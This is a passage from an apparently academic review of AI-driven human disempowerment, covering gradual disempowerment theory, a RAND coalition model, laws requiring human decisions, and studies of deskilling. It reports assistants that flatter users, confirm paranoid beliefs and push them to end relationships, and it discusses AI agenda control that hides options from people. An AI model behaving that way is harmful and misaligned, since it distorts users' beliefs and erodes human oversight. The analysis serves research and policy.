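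Butler made a similar argument in 1863. The obvious objection was that people select the machines, as breeders select dogs, and so should end up with obedient ones. Hendrycks can answer that competition leaves companies little choice, because a company that picks a slower but more considerate agent loses to one that doesn't. This is a better answer than any Butler gave. But companies also have strong reasons to select agents that obey them, so the argument better explains how the public could lose influence than how the companies' owners could.

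### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues combined these ideas in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which gave the hypothesis its name. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems mostly serve people at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's labour and thought in order to function.
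3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, people will have less influence of both kinds, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system makes the others worse. An industry can use its wealth to influence the law, for instance, and then use the law to become wealthier.
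6. If the drift goes far enough, people will be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

None of this requires an AI system to resist anybody. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) still counts the scenario as close to its definition of loss of control, though Kulveit and colleagues do not use that label. It also discusses Adam Bales's distinction between AI systems that exercise power over people and AI systems that simply come to play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Gradual disempowerment fits the second description better.

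The argument's most original idea is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A factory owner who pays badly and ignores safety will lose his workers. A government that neglects schools and hospitals will collect less tax. Good laws and good intentions, which usually get the credit for decent treatment, may also contribute, but institutions have always needed workers and taxpayers, so nobody has seen how well laws and intentions would protect people without that need.

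### What the economy, the state and culture need people for

Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending in the United States at about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. They put labour's share, which is what people receive for their work, at about 60%. Companies therefore produce mostly what households want to buy, and households can afford it mostly because companies need their work.

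If AI did most of the work, labour's share would fall, but consumer spending's share of GDP might not. If labour's share fell from 60% to 10% and the owners of capital spent their gains on themselves, consumer spending could stay at 70% of GDP while most households bought very little. The economy would still respond to consumers, but to far fewer of them. If automated companies mostly bought from each other, as in Critch's story, consumer spending's share would fall too.

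States need people to pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed. Automated forces might not refuse such an order. Kulveit, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, compares a state run mostly by AI to today's oil states, which he says tend to be authoritarian because they don't depend on taxes from most of their citizens.

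The comparison is suggestive, but political scientists disagree about whether oil causes authoritarian rule. Michael Ross found in 2001 that it hinders democracy, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, found in 2011 that it does not. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one, which gives some hope that strong institutions could survive when a state no longer needs its citizens' money. However, Norway still needs its citizens as soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and Kulveit worries that AI could replace them in those roles too.

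The argument about culture is more speculative. People create stories, songs and beliefs and pass them on, so a belief that quickly killed everyone who held it would die out. If AI systems produce much of a culture and make up much of its audience, ideas could spread whether or not they are good for people. This seems possible, but relying on people to pass on culture has never been a very strong safeguard against harmful ideas. Foot-binding lasted for centuries in China, although it crippled many of the women who passed it on to their daughters.

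### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be comfortable or even rich, but they control a shrinking share of the economy and of what happens. In *absolute* disempowerment, people can no longer reliably meet their own needs.

Suppose people control 90 of an economy's 100 units. The economy then grows to 10,000 units, of which they control 900. They are ten times as rich, but their share has fallen from 90% to 9%. This may not seem like a disaster, and most people would accept a smaller share of the world in exchange for ten times the income.

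But a falling share can turn into real poverty if people need things that are in short supply. If automated companies buy land for solar panels and data centres, they may bid up the price of land and therefore of food. If food becomes twenty times as expensive, people whose incomes have risen tenfold can buy only half as much. They would then need political influence to protect themselves, which they might no longer have.

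*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says people would need practical ways to shape important aims, challenge decisions and change the rules for AI in order to have that influence. They would not need to supervise every action or understand every machine. The paper warns that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. For example, a parliament might still meet and vote, but only on laws that make no difference to what the automated economy does.

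### A committee with two AI members

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) tried to make such losses measurable. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if it can get what its members agree on, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member. They propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

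They describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. An organisation can remove people from a decision ("human disenfranchisement"), give AI systems a part in making it ("AI enfranchisement"), or let AI systems determine which options people see ("AI agenda control").

For example, in a committee of five people that decides by majority, any group of three or more members can win a vote. There are 10 possible groups of three, 5 of four and 1 of five, so the committee has 16 decisive coalitions.

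| Committee | Decisive coalitions | All-human decisive coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Five people | 16 | 16 |
| Three people, two seats abolished | 4 | 4 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 16 | 1 |
| Five people, AI selects the options | 16 | 16 |

If the committee abolishes two seats, any two of the remaining three people can win. Every winning coalition is still human, but there are fewer of them and the minimal ones are smaller. If AI systems take the two seats instead, the number of winning coalitions and their minimum size stay the same, and only their composition changes. Of the ten minimal coalitions, one consists of three people, six of two people and one AI system, and three of one person and both AI systems. The people can still win without the AI systems, but only if all three agree.

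None of these numbers changes when AI selects the options, yet the effect may be the largest of all, as the earlier example of Anna, Bert and Clara shows. By two votes to one, they preferred a film to music, music to a quiet evening, and a quiet evening to a film. The quiet evening wins if software leaves music off the list, the film wins if it leaves off the quiet evening, and music wins if it leaves off the film. The software can therefore bring about any of the three results by hiding one option, although only the residents vote.

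A broader measure would count the coalitions that can obtain any existing option, including those left off the list. A majority can't choose an option it has never seen, so for the hidden options the number of all-human decisive coalitions falls from 16 to zero. This measure is closer to Boudreaux's concern in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), where he calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people wouldn't know about the options that AI had excluded. The evaluations he and Moon recommend would cover who shapes the options as well as who decides between them.

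The count of all-human coalitions also doesn't show whose wishes an AI member represents. If the two AI systems vote exactly as two absent colleagues would have voted, the five people have as much influence as before, even though the table shows only one all-human coalition. But if both systems run the same model and always vote alike, they win unless all three people oppose them. If the people vote at random, the systems win 7 times out of 8, whereas any one member of the original committee would have been on the winning side 11 times out of 16.

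Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Machines need not be in charge in that state. A human dictator fits the description, and so does a jury that must be unanimous to convict or acquit, since its one decisive coalition is the whole jury. So who is in the coalition matters at least as much as how many coalitions there are.

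Most decisions outside committees have no voting rule. For these, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many different tasks a system handles. He is more interested in the trend than in any single figure, since each handover may be reasonable but together they may leave nobody really deciding. The override rate is hard to interpret, though, because a doctor who never overrides a diagnostic program may have stopped thinking, or the program may be very good.

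### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

An optimist about value alignment could say that all this describes AI systems that aren't really aligned. If people value having a say in their own future, an AI adviser that shared their values would warn them before they lost it. A politician's AI assistant, for example, could point out that a new contract would make the tax office unable to operate without its supplier.

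Aligned AI could also help people act together, which the boards in Critch's story fail to do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a possible legislature with millions of members, each an AI trained on one person's needs and political views. Each AI would ask that person to vote directly on the issues she cares about most. The article also describes generative social choice, in which AI systems learn what individuals want and draft proposals that a large majority would support. Such tools might give some influence to people who now have none because they lack the time or money for politics.

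Ownership is another possible safeguard. Christiano argued in reply to Critch that if people who own capital spend only a little of what it earns, their share of total wealth shrinks very slowly. Suppose most of the economy's owners reinvest 99% of their returns, while human families reinvest 95% because they need to buy food. If everyone earns the same rate of return, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the families' share will have fallen by about 31%. This would disempower them slightly relative to other owners, but their wealth would have grown almost 6,900-fold.

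This helps people who own capital, but many households own very little. A government could tax automated companies and share out the proceeds, or give every citizen shares. People can keep political influence without doing paid work, as pensioners do in most democracies, where politicians are eager to win their support. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that depend on workers, most of whom have parents and expect to grow old. If the state no longer depended on any of its citizens, the courts that protect their shares and the parliament that sets their benefits might become less attentive to them. Laws can outlast the conditions that produced them, but it is hard to say for how long.

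Competition is a more serious problem for the optimist. CBS News imagines a hammer company whose owner doesn't want to dismiss workers she has known for years. Then a rival buys robots and sells cheaper hammers. To add our own figures, suppose she rates the outcome at 10 if neither company automates, 14 if only hers does, 0 if only her rival's does, and 5 if both do, and her rival has matching preferences. Whatever the rival does, she is better off automating, since 14 is more than 10 and 5 is more than 0. An AI adviser that understood her values perfectly would therefore tell her to automate. Her rival's adviser would give the same advice, and both owners would end up with 5 when they could have had 10.

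Their advisers might instead help them negotiate an agreement, which would get them back to 10. But two companies that agree not to cut costs may be breaking competition law, and their customers could fairly object to paying more for hammers. The owners would also need to stop a third company from entering the market with robots. Their problem is that nobody can make a rule that binds everyone, and better advice doesn't change that.

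Military competition may be harder still to restrain, because no government has authority over all the competing armies. If one side lets AI make decisions in battle, its enemies will feel pressure to do the same, since forces that wait for human approval will react more slowly.

AI may also be aligned with only some people. In a podcast episode by Qureshi, a speaker describes companies that replace their employees with AI systems loyal to a few people at the top. An executive who wants to do something outrageous has to worry that employees will object, resign or tell a journalist, but he would not have to worry about this with a perfectly loyal AI workforce. In this case, better intent alignment makes everyone else lose more influence.

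Giving everybody a loyal AI would help only if the AIs were roughly equal. A tenant's assistant may be entirely loyal to her, but if her landlord can afford a thousand times as much computing power, his assistant will probably find more clauses in the lease that favor him. The personal representatives described in AI Frontiers would face the same problem when negotiating with large companies.

Before AI replaces people outright, it will often work alongside them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, suggests that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work reflects human values less well.

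So intent alignment alone would not prevent gradual disempowerment. AI that served everyone's considered values might well prevent much of it, but companies and governments commission most AI systems, and they have their own aims. This is why some researchers want full-stack alignment, which would change the institutions as well as the machines. Alignment is still valuable, because people trying to reform an institution will find it much easier if the AI they rely on is truthful.

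### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, bases a detailed critique of gradual disempowerment on the point that workers who lose their jobs and citizens who lose their influence are unlikely to accept it quietly. He examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues together with a related scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He thinks both treat technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers, the same complaint that the historians of the bicycle made about Ellul.

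Jedlička's central objection is that both scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, as when economic power is used to gain political power. He argues that there would also be negative feedback, which slows or reverses a trend. People act on their interpretations of what is happening to them, and this can change what happens next. If depositors believe that a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, if people believe that AI is taking their place, they may organise against it whether or not the belief is accurate.

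Jedlička gives many examples of resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He points out that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may therefore be better at organising. He also expects some people to defend AI because their jobs depend on it or they have grown attached to it, and others to resist it because they feel it restricts their freedom. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals", which is very different from a slow decline that nobody opposes.

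Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere, because institutions differ. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States relies largely on voluntary measures. Early decisions can have lasting effects too. In 1846 the British parliament settled a dispute between railway companies by fixing the width of the track, and that choice was hard to reverse.

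He proposes the term *social singularity* for the point at which people react to the expected arrival of very advanced AI strongly enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology exists. People might even prevent an AI takeover because it was predicted.

Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this, since their scenario includes an AI-equipped security apparatus that could prevent a revolution. Jedlička notes that they compare people in the absolute version to "cattle in an industrial farm". But he thinks they give the possibility of conflict too little attention, which seems a fair criticism of a paper about the future of whole societies.

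Another reply is that resistance often depends on the people who resist being needed. The screenwriters could bargain because the studios had few other ways to get scripts. The Luddites had less leverage because machines could do much of their work, and the government sent soldiers against them. Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. If AI makes strikes ineffective and can replace the soldiers, people may be just as angry but have fewer ways to get results. On this view, resistance is most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still need the people who resist.

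Kulveit and colleagues describe what they expect to happen if people don't act, but they don't predict that nobody will. They recommend measuring how far people have lost influence, preventing AI from gaining too much, and strengthening the influence people have. They would welcome some of the responses that Jedlička predicts.

Differences between countries make a uniform global decline in people's influence less likely, but a country that restricts AI may worry about falling behind one that does not. Early decisions that are hard to reverse can either protect people's influence or lock in an arrangement that excludes them.

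Jedlička does not offer a predictive model, and he allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts it. Failed revolts might even strengthen the existing order. His paper gives good reasons to expect a rougher transition than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, but weaker reasons to expect a different outcome.

### How likely experts think it is

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI, including the loss of human agency. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see each other's answers, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds in late 2025 and covered the five years to late 2030.

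The experts did not place loss of human agency among the five most severe risks. They gave every risk on the list more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if companies and governments took pragmatic steps to reduce it. Only five risks stayed above 10% under that assumption, and loss of human agency was not among them, so its estimate was between 5% and 10%.

Those numbers are high for a catastrophe, partly because of how the term was defined. A risk counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. A $100 billion loss is less than 0.5% of what the United States produces in a year, and is far less severe than humanity losing control of its future. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated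 frequencies.

Five years is a short time to judge a gradual process. An expert could think people will likely lose most of their influence by 2060 and still give a low figure for 2030. The experts' high ratings for two possible causes of such a loss may be more informative. Competitive dynamics, such as races between developers or between states, tied for the highest average severity, 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the experts gave them a 16.6% chance of catastrophe without new measures to reduce them. The concentration of power was also among the top five, and its chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% even with the pragmatic steps.

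The experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to these risks, and gave developers, governments and regulators most of the responsibility for dealing with them. People often rely on others for their safety, as airline passengers do. But this works only if they can put pressure on those responsible, and people lose that ability in gradual disempowerment.

### Laws that require a human decision

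The law could preserve people's influence by requiring that a person take part in important decisions. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in the coalitions that decide about democratic government, military action and critical infrastructure. In the committee of five, requiring at least two human votes for any decision would rule out the three minimal coalitions in which one person votes with both machines.

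Once the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, Article 14 of its AI Act will require providers of systems used in areas such as hiring and credit to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other features, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

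California's 2026 measure is narrower and aims to stop employers from leaving firing decisions entirely to software. This gives a worker someone to argue with, who might know that she missed her targets because she was training two new colleagues.

The obvious way to satisfy such a rule is to have someone click "approve". A manager who has to review 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If she also has to justify every disagreement with the software to her own manager, she will probably disagree very rarely. In the RAND model, she belongs to every decisive coalition because nothing happens without her, yet she has almost no influence. CBS News describes the general danger as people becoming thoughtless "approvers".

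EU data protection law restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates scores that banks use to decide whether to lend. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't necessarily avoid the restriction by having an employee sign the refusal.

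Better rules may still require more than people can do. In a 2022 review of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, the researcher Ben Green concluded that people mostly cannot perform the required oversight. He also warned that the policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and let its makers blame whoever was supposed to oversee it. The passenger who has to take over a driverless car at the last second is in a similar position.

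*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues for semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control, but adds that their benefits depend on how people are involved. Software companies usually try to remove every obstacle from their products. In the CBS News article, Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, recommends putting some back at chosen points so that people have to stop and pay attention. For instance, the hiring software could prompt a manager to write down her own view of a candidate before showing her a recommendation.

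This would slow companies down and give competitors without such steps an advantage, so the requirement would probably have to apply to all of them. Regulators would also need to know whether the reviewers were really deciding. They could test this by mixing some deliberately bad recommendations in with the real ones and seeing how many the reviewers reject. Airports test their baggage screeners in much the same way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of ordinary suitcases. Counting overrides would not be enough, because people have few reasons to override good software.

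## From 2022: handing judgement and skill to AI assistants

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, hundreds of millions of people have started to consult AI assistants about their relationships, health, work and studies. They do this by choice, mostly because they find the answers helpful, whereas a manager who approves 300 recommendations a day usually has an employer who wants her to hurry. Regularly consulting assistants could weaken people's own judgement even if the assistants do exactly what they ask. That would matter for politics too, because a vote is worth less to someone who can no longer work out what she wants to vote for.

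### Situational disempowerment

Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, which appeared in January 2026, calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
2. her value judgements are not authentic to her values, or
3. her actions do not fit her values.

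Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might describe the forest correctly but pressure her, without her noticing, into thinking economic needs should come first. Or she might understand what the forest is and want to protect it, but be short of time and ask the assistant to write her public comment. The comment might then fail to express her position.

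Under this definition, following a doctor's advice is not disempowering in itself. Nor is living far from one's friends, even for someone who values friendship, as long as she understands her situation and acts on her values. The definition therefore concerns autonomy more than agency. But it also requires an accurate understanding of one's situation, which Frankfurt's account of autonomy does not, since a woman could wholeheartedly support the project only because an assistant had misdescribed the forest.

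The second condition is the hardest to apply. If she talks to an assistant and decides that jobs matter more than trees, she may have given in to pressure or heard a good argument. A transcript rarely shows which, since it doesn't record what she valued beforehand. Sharma and his colleagues therefore mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who knows more than the patient and controls access to medicines. That position makes harm possible, but whether the patient is harmed depends on how the doctor uses it.

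### A week of conversations with Claude

The sample consisted of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, the rating is mild if a user occasionally asks what the AI thinks about a moral question, and severe if the user trusts no ethical guidance except the AI's.

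To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of distortion and four for risk factors such as emotional attachment to the AI. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A rater who always answered "mild" would also be within one level of every label except "severe", so the 96% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. In a separate check, the small model wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus 4.5 rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion.

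| What the conversation may distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none detected |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The last column also covers conversations with only moderate potential, so it isn't a share of the column before it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

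In the severe cases, the AI answered "CONFIRMED" when people claimed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told people they must leave them. It wrote romantic messages word for word, with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them. Some people sent such messages and came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition. People who had adopted a false belief mostly went on believing it, and some ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators.

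These percentages are small, but assistants have many users. If people hold 100 million conversations a day with an assistant, a rate of 0.076% means 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rate is uncertain, though. In the sample it amounts to about 1,140 conversations, roughly one in a hundred of those that Opus 4.5 rated. If Opus 4.5 wrongly called one conversation in 200 severe, about half of the 1,140 would be mistakes, and a check on 50 conversations is too small to rule that out. *Who's in Charge?* warns against treating its figures as precise estimates.

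Finding no cases for value judgements is weak evidence that assistants don't change people's values. The method could find such a case only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values have shifted may see nothing to regret. A study of single conversations would also miss gradual change. It would still count a conversation as potential disempowerment if the user ignored the AI's advice the next morning.

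The study covered one company's product, so its findings may not apply to other assistants, and two of its four authors work for that company. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or users' reasons for leaving ratings had changed.

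### Flattery and approval

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations on average. Sharma and his colleagues can only guess why. People enjoy agreement and may not notice how it affects them, or they may really want someone else to decide. Each rating also applies to a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated an assistant that challenged them.

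Ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, often because they already regretted it, but stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs. Approval seems to fall when people discover the harm, and someone who has just adopted a false belief, for example that his neighbours are spying on him, hasn't discovered the harm.

This is a problem for companies that train models on approval. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy. In the Claude conversations, the AI most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic agreement, and outright invention was rare. A company could therefore stop its assistant from making things up and still leave most of this risk.

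Approval ratings are only one part of modern training. The researchers also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answers. Selecting from more answers barely changed how often the chosen one was disempowering. On this evidence, training with the preference model doesn't cause the problem, but it probably won't fix it either.

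Flattery may also affect how people treat each other. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Myra Cheng and others suggesting that flattering assistants make people see less of their own responsibility for a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. Someone who has quarrelled with her sister may feel better after an hour with such an assistant and be less likely to phone her. She would be acting freely and on her own view of the quarrel, but the assistant would have told her only what supports that view.

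### Doctors who search with AI

Assistants could also weaken judgement by taking over the practice that maintains it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor searches.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies the doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

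The result is worrying for patients, but the study was not a randomised experiment, so the patients and the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Doctors who do that many more procedures may miss more even if they have lost no skill.

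A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of procedures at first, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after losing it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the first and last figures did not differ significantly. For the six experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, with no significant change at any stage.

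Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the lapse is temporary and resembles inattention more than lost skill. Alternatively, AI may have made no difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors because they never relied on it. The trial also can't exclude a moderate loss, since the confidence interval for these experienced doctors ranges from a small improvement to a fall of about five points.

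### People who learn with AI

An expert who hands work to an AI assistant may lose a skill, and a beginner who does so may never acquire it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with programmers. InfoQ (2026) describes the 52 participants as mostly junior engineers, all of whom had used the language Python weekly for at least a year. Shen and Tamkin randomly chose who could use an AI assistant for two tasks with Trio, a programming library new to the participants. All participants then took a quiz.

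Anthropic, which ran the study, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could easily have been chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need when they check a machine's work.

Within the AI group, those who asked the assistant to explain concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious or capable ones may have chosen to ask questions, so we can't tell from these scores whether asking for explanations protects learning.

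Delegation can also leave people with little memory of their own work. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment with 55 students. Those with ChatGPT took about six minutes on one task, compared with about eleven for those without it. Two days later, 12 of the 29 students who had used ChatGPT could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the other 26.

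Other experiments found that AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students studied with or without an AI assistant and then took a test that banned AI. Access to the assistant raised scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, more than the researchers would expect from a large difference in college grades, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Some students with access broke the rules on the first test. The gain fell to 0.15 of a standard deviation when the researchers excluded those who admitted it, but stayed close to a quarter when they excluded those whom the proctors had caught. Fan (2026) reports in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that the experiment had 211 participants and that those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

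The clearest evidence that design matters comes from an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, summarised by Fan, with about a thousand high-school students. Students using an ordinary version of OpenAI's GPT-4 did 48% better on maths practice problems, but then scored 17% lower than other students on an exam without it. Students using a second version, which gave hints instead of solutions, did 127% better in practice, and their exam scores showed no detectable loss. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, differences in the students' curiosity cannot explain this result.

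In another trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. In this trial, the AI commented on people's work instead of doing it for them.

Fan expresses the general point by separating a person's output now, Y, from the change in what she can do without the tool,

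ΔK = K₁ − K₀,

where K₀ is her unaided ability before a period of use and K₁ her unaided ability afterwards, including on new problems and after some time has passed. AI companies observe Y in millions of conversations but almost never observe ΔK. Experiments measure ΔK, but in at most about a thousand people at a time. Fan therefore concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is making whole populations more or less skilled.

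Data from learning platforms come closest to an answer. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Fan examines millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over almost three years. Fan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the kind of problem it could solve, and their later scores fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. The rise presumably reflects students who let ChatGPT take the test. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and emphasises that those who practise with AI's help can produce the same work as those who let AI replace the practice.

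### Which lost skills matter

*Who's in Charge?* counts the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the skill was integral to seeing the world accurately, sensing what matters, or acting on one's values. It gives the example of sailors who could once navigate by the stars and now use satellite navigation. They have lost a skill, but they still decide where to sail and are more likely to get there.

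That seems roughly right, though the example is easier than most. A navigator with a faulty receiver will eventually see a lighthouse where there shouldn't be one. Someone who asks an assistant whether her husband is manipulating her can check the answer only against her own judgement of people, which she is using less and less. So losing a skill is more dangerous when people need it to notice that the machine has gone wrong, as programmers need to be able to find errors in code.

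It also matters whether a person values a skill only for its results. A man who can't do long division has lost nothing he cares about if his calculator works. But a man who can no longer write a letter of condolence without help has lost part of what made the letter worth sending, even if the assistant writes a better one. He might reply that he was never good at it and that his friend deserves kind words, whoever writes them. If he reads the draft, changes what isn't true of his friend and means the rest, the letter still expresses his values, and the assistant has made him better able to act on them.

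A doctor who finds fewer adenomas is no less autonomous, but her patients may die. If every doctor comes to need the software, hospitals will also find it harder to reject a bad update or leave a supplier that changes its terms, the kind of dependence Butler described. Lost skill also weakens the case for human control. In the off-switch game, a robot has less reason to defer to a person who makes more mistakes, so a well-designed machine has better grounds for overruling people who have stopped practising.

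A society doesn't need everyone to keep every skill. Ships can carry one officer who can navigate by the stars, and hospitals can have doctors do some colonoscopies without AI. This works less well for the judgement people need to run their own lives, because nobody else can practise it for them.

### The alignment myopia argument

Denton and colleagues, who all work at Google, think the way companies train assistants makes these problems worse. They call a narrow focus on what users prefer in the moment *alignment myopia*. Training on ratings and comparisons of answers relies on the assumption that immediate preferences are a good guide to what will benefit people over time. They argue that this assumption often fails in four areas: people's thinking, their relationships, their emotional lives, and their sense of identity and agency. For example, an AI companion may relieve loneliness tonight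 but make human friends, who get angry and have needs of their own, seem like too much effort.

The paper reviews other people's research, adds no new data and describes training as only one cause among several. Its central claim has some support from the Claude ratings, in which users approved of conversations that could harm them, and from the mathematics experiment, in which the ordinary tutor improved practice results but lowered exam scores. However, the tutor that gave hints improved practice results even more, so a company that trained its tutor on those results alone would have picked the better version. Immediate results therefore sometimes favour the design that is also better in the long run, and it takes experiments to find out when.

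Denton and colleagues want training to take account of effects over days, months and years, but they admit that this is hard. Researchers can ask people to keep diaries or survey the same people repeatedly, but neither method produces nearly as many ratings as training uses. It is also difficult to know whether a person's loneliness has anything to do with her chatbot. The results usually arrive after the company has finished building the model.

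Measuring success over a longer period can also go wrong. Denton and colleagues note that when social media platforms moved from counting clicks to measuring "long-term value", they mostly measured whether users kept coming back, which can reward addiction. Asking users a year later whether they are satisfied wouldn't avoid the problem, because a system that optimises over a longer period has more to gain from changing what people want, as in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories. For example, an assistant could score well by lowering its user's expectations of her friends.

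Training would be safer if it used an outcome that the assistant cannot improve by changing what its user wants. Some skills offer such an outcome. For example, a student can be tested on solving equations without the assistant. There is no comparable test for friendship or self-knowledge, which are closer to the subjects in which the Claude study found the highest rates.

Training for people's long-term good also risks paternalism, as Denton and colleagues acknowledge. People and cultures disagree about what a good life is. A company that decides its users should be more self-reliant is choosing values for them, and may have less right to do so than the users who asked for a quick answer. For example, a mother who wants a finished letter to the housing office at midnight does not need practice at developing her own writing voice.

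### Designs that preserve agency

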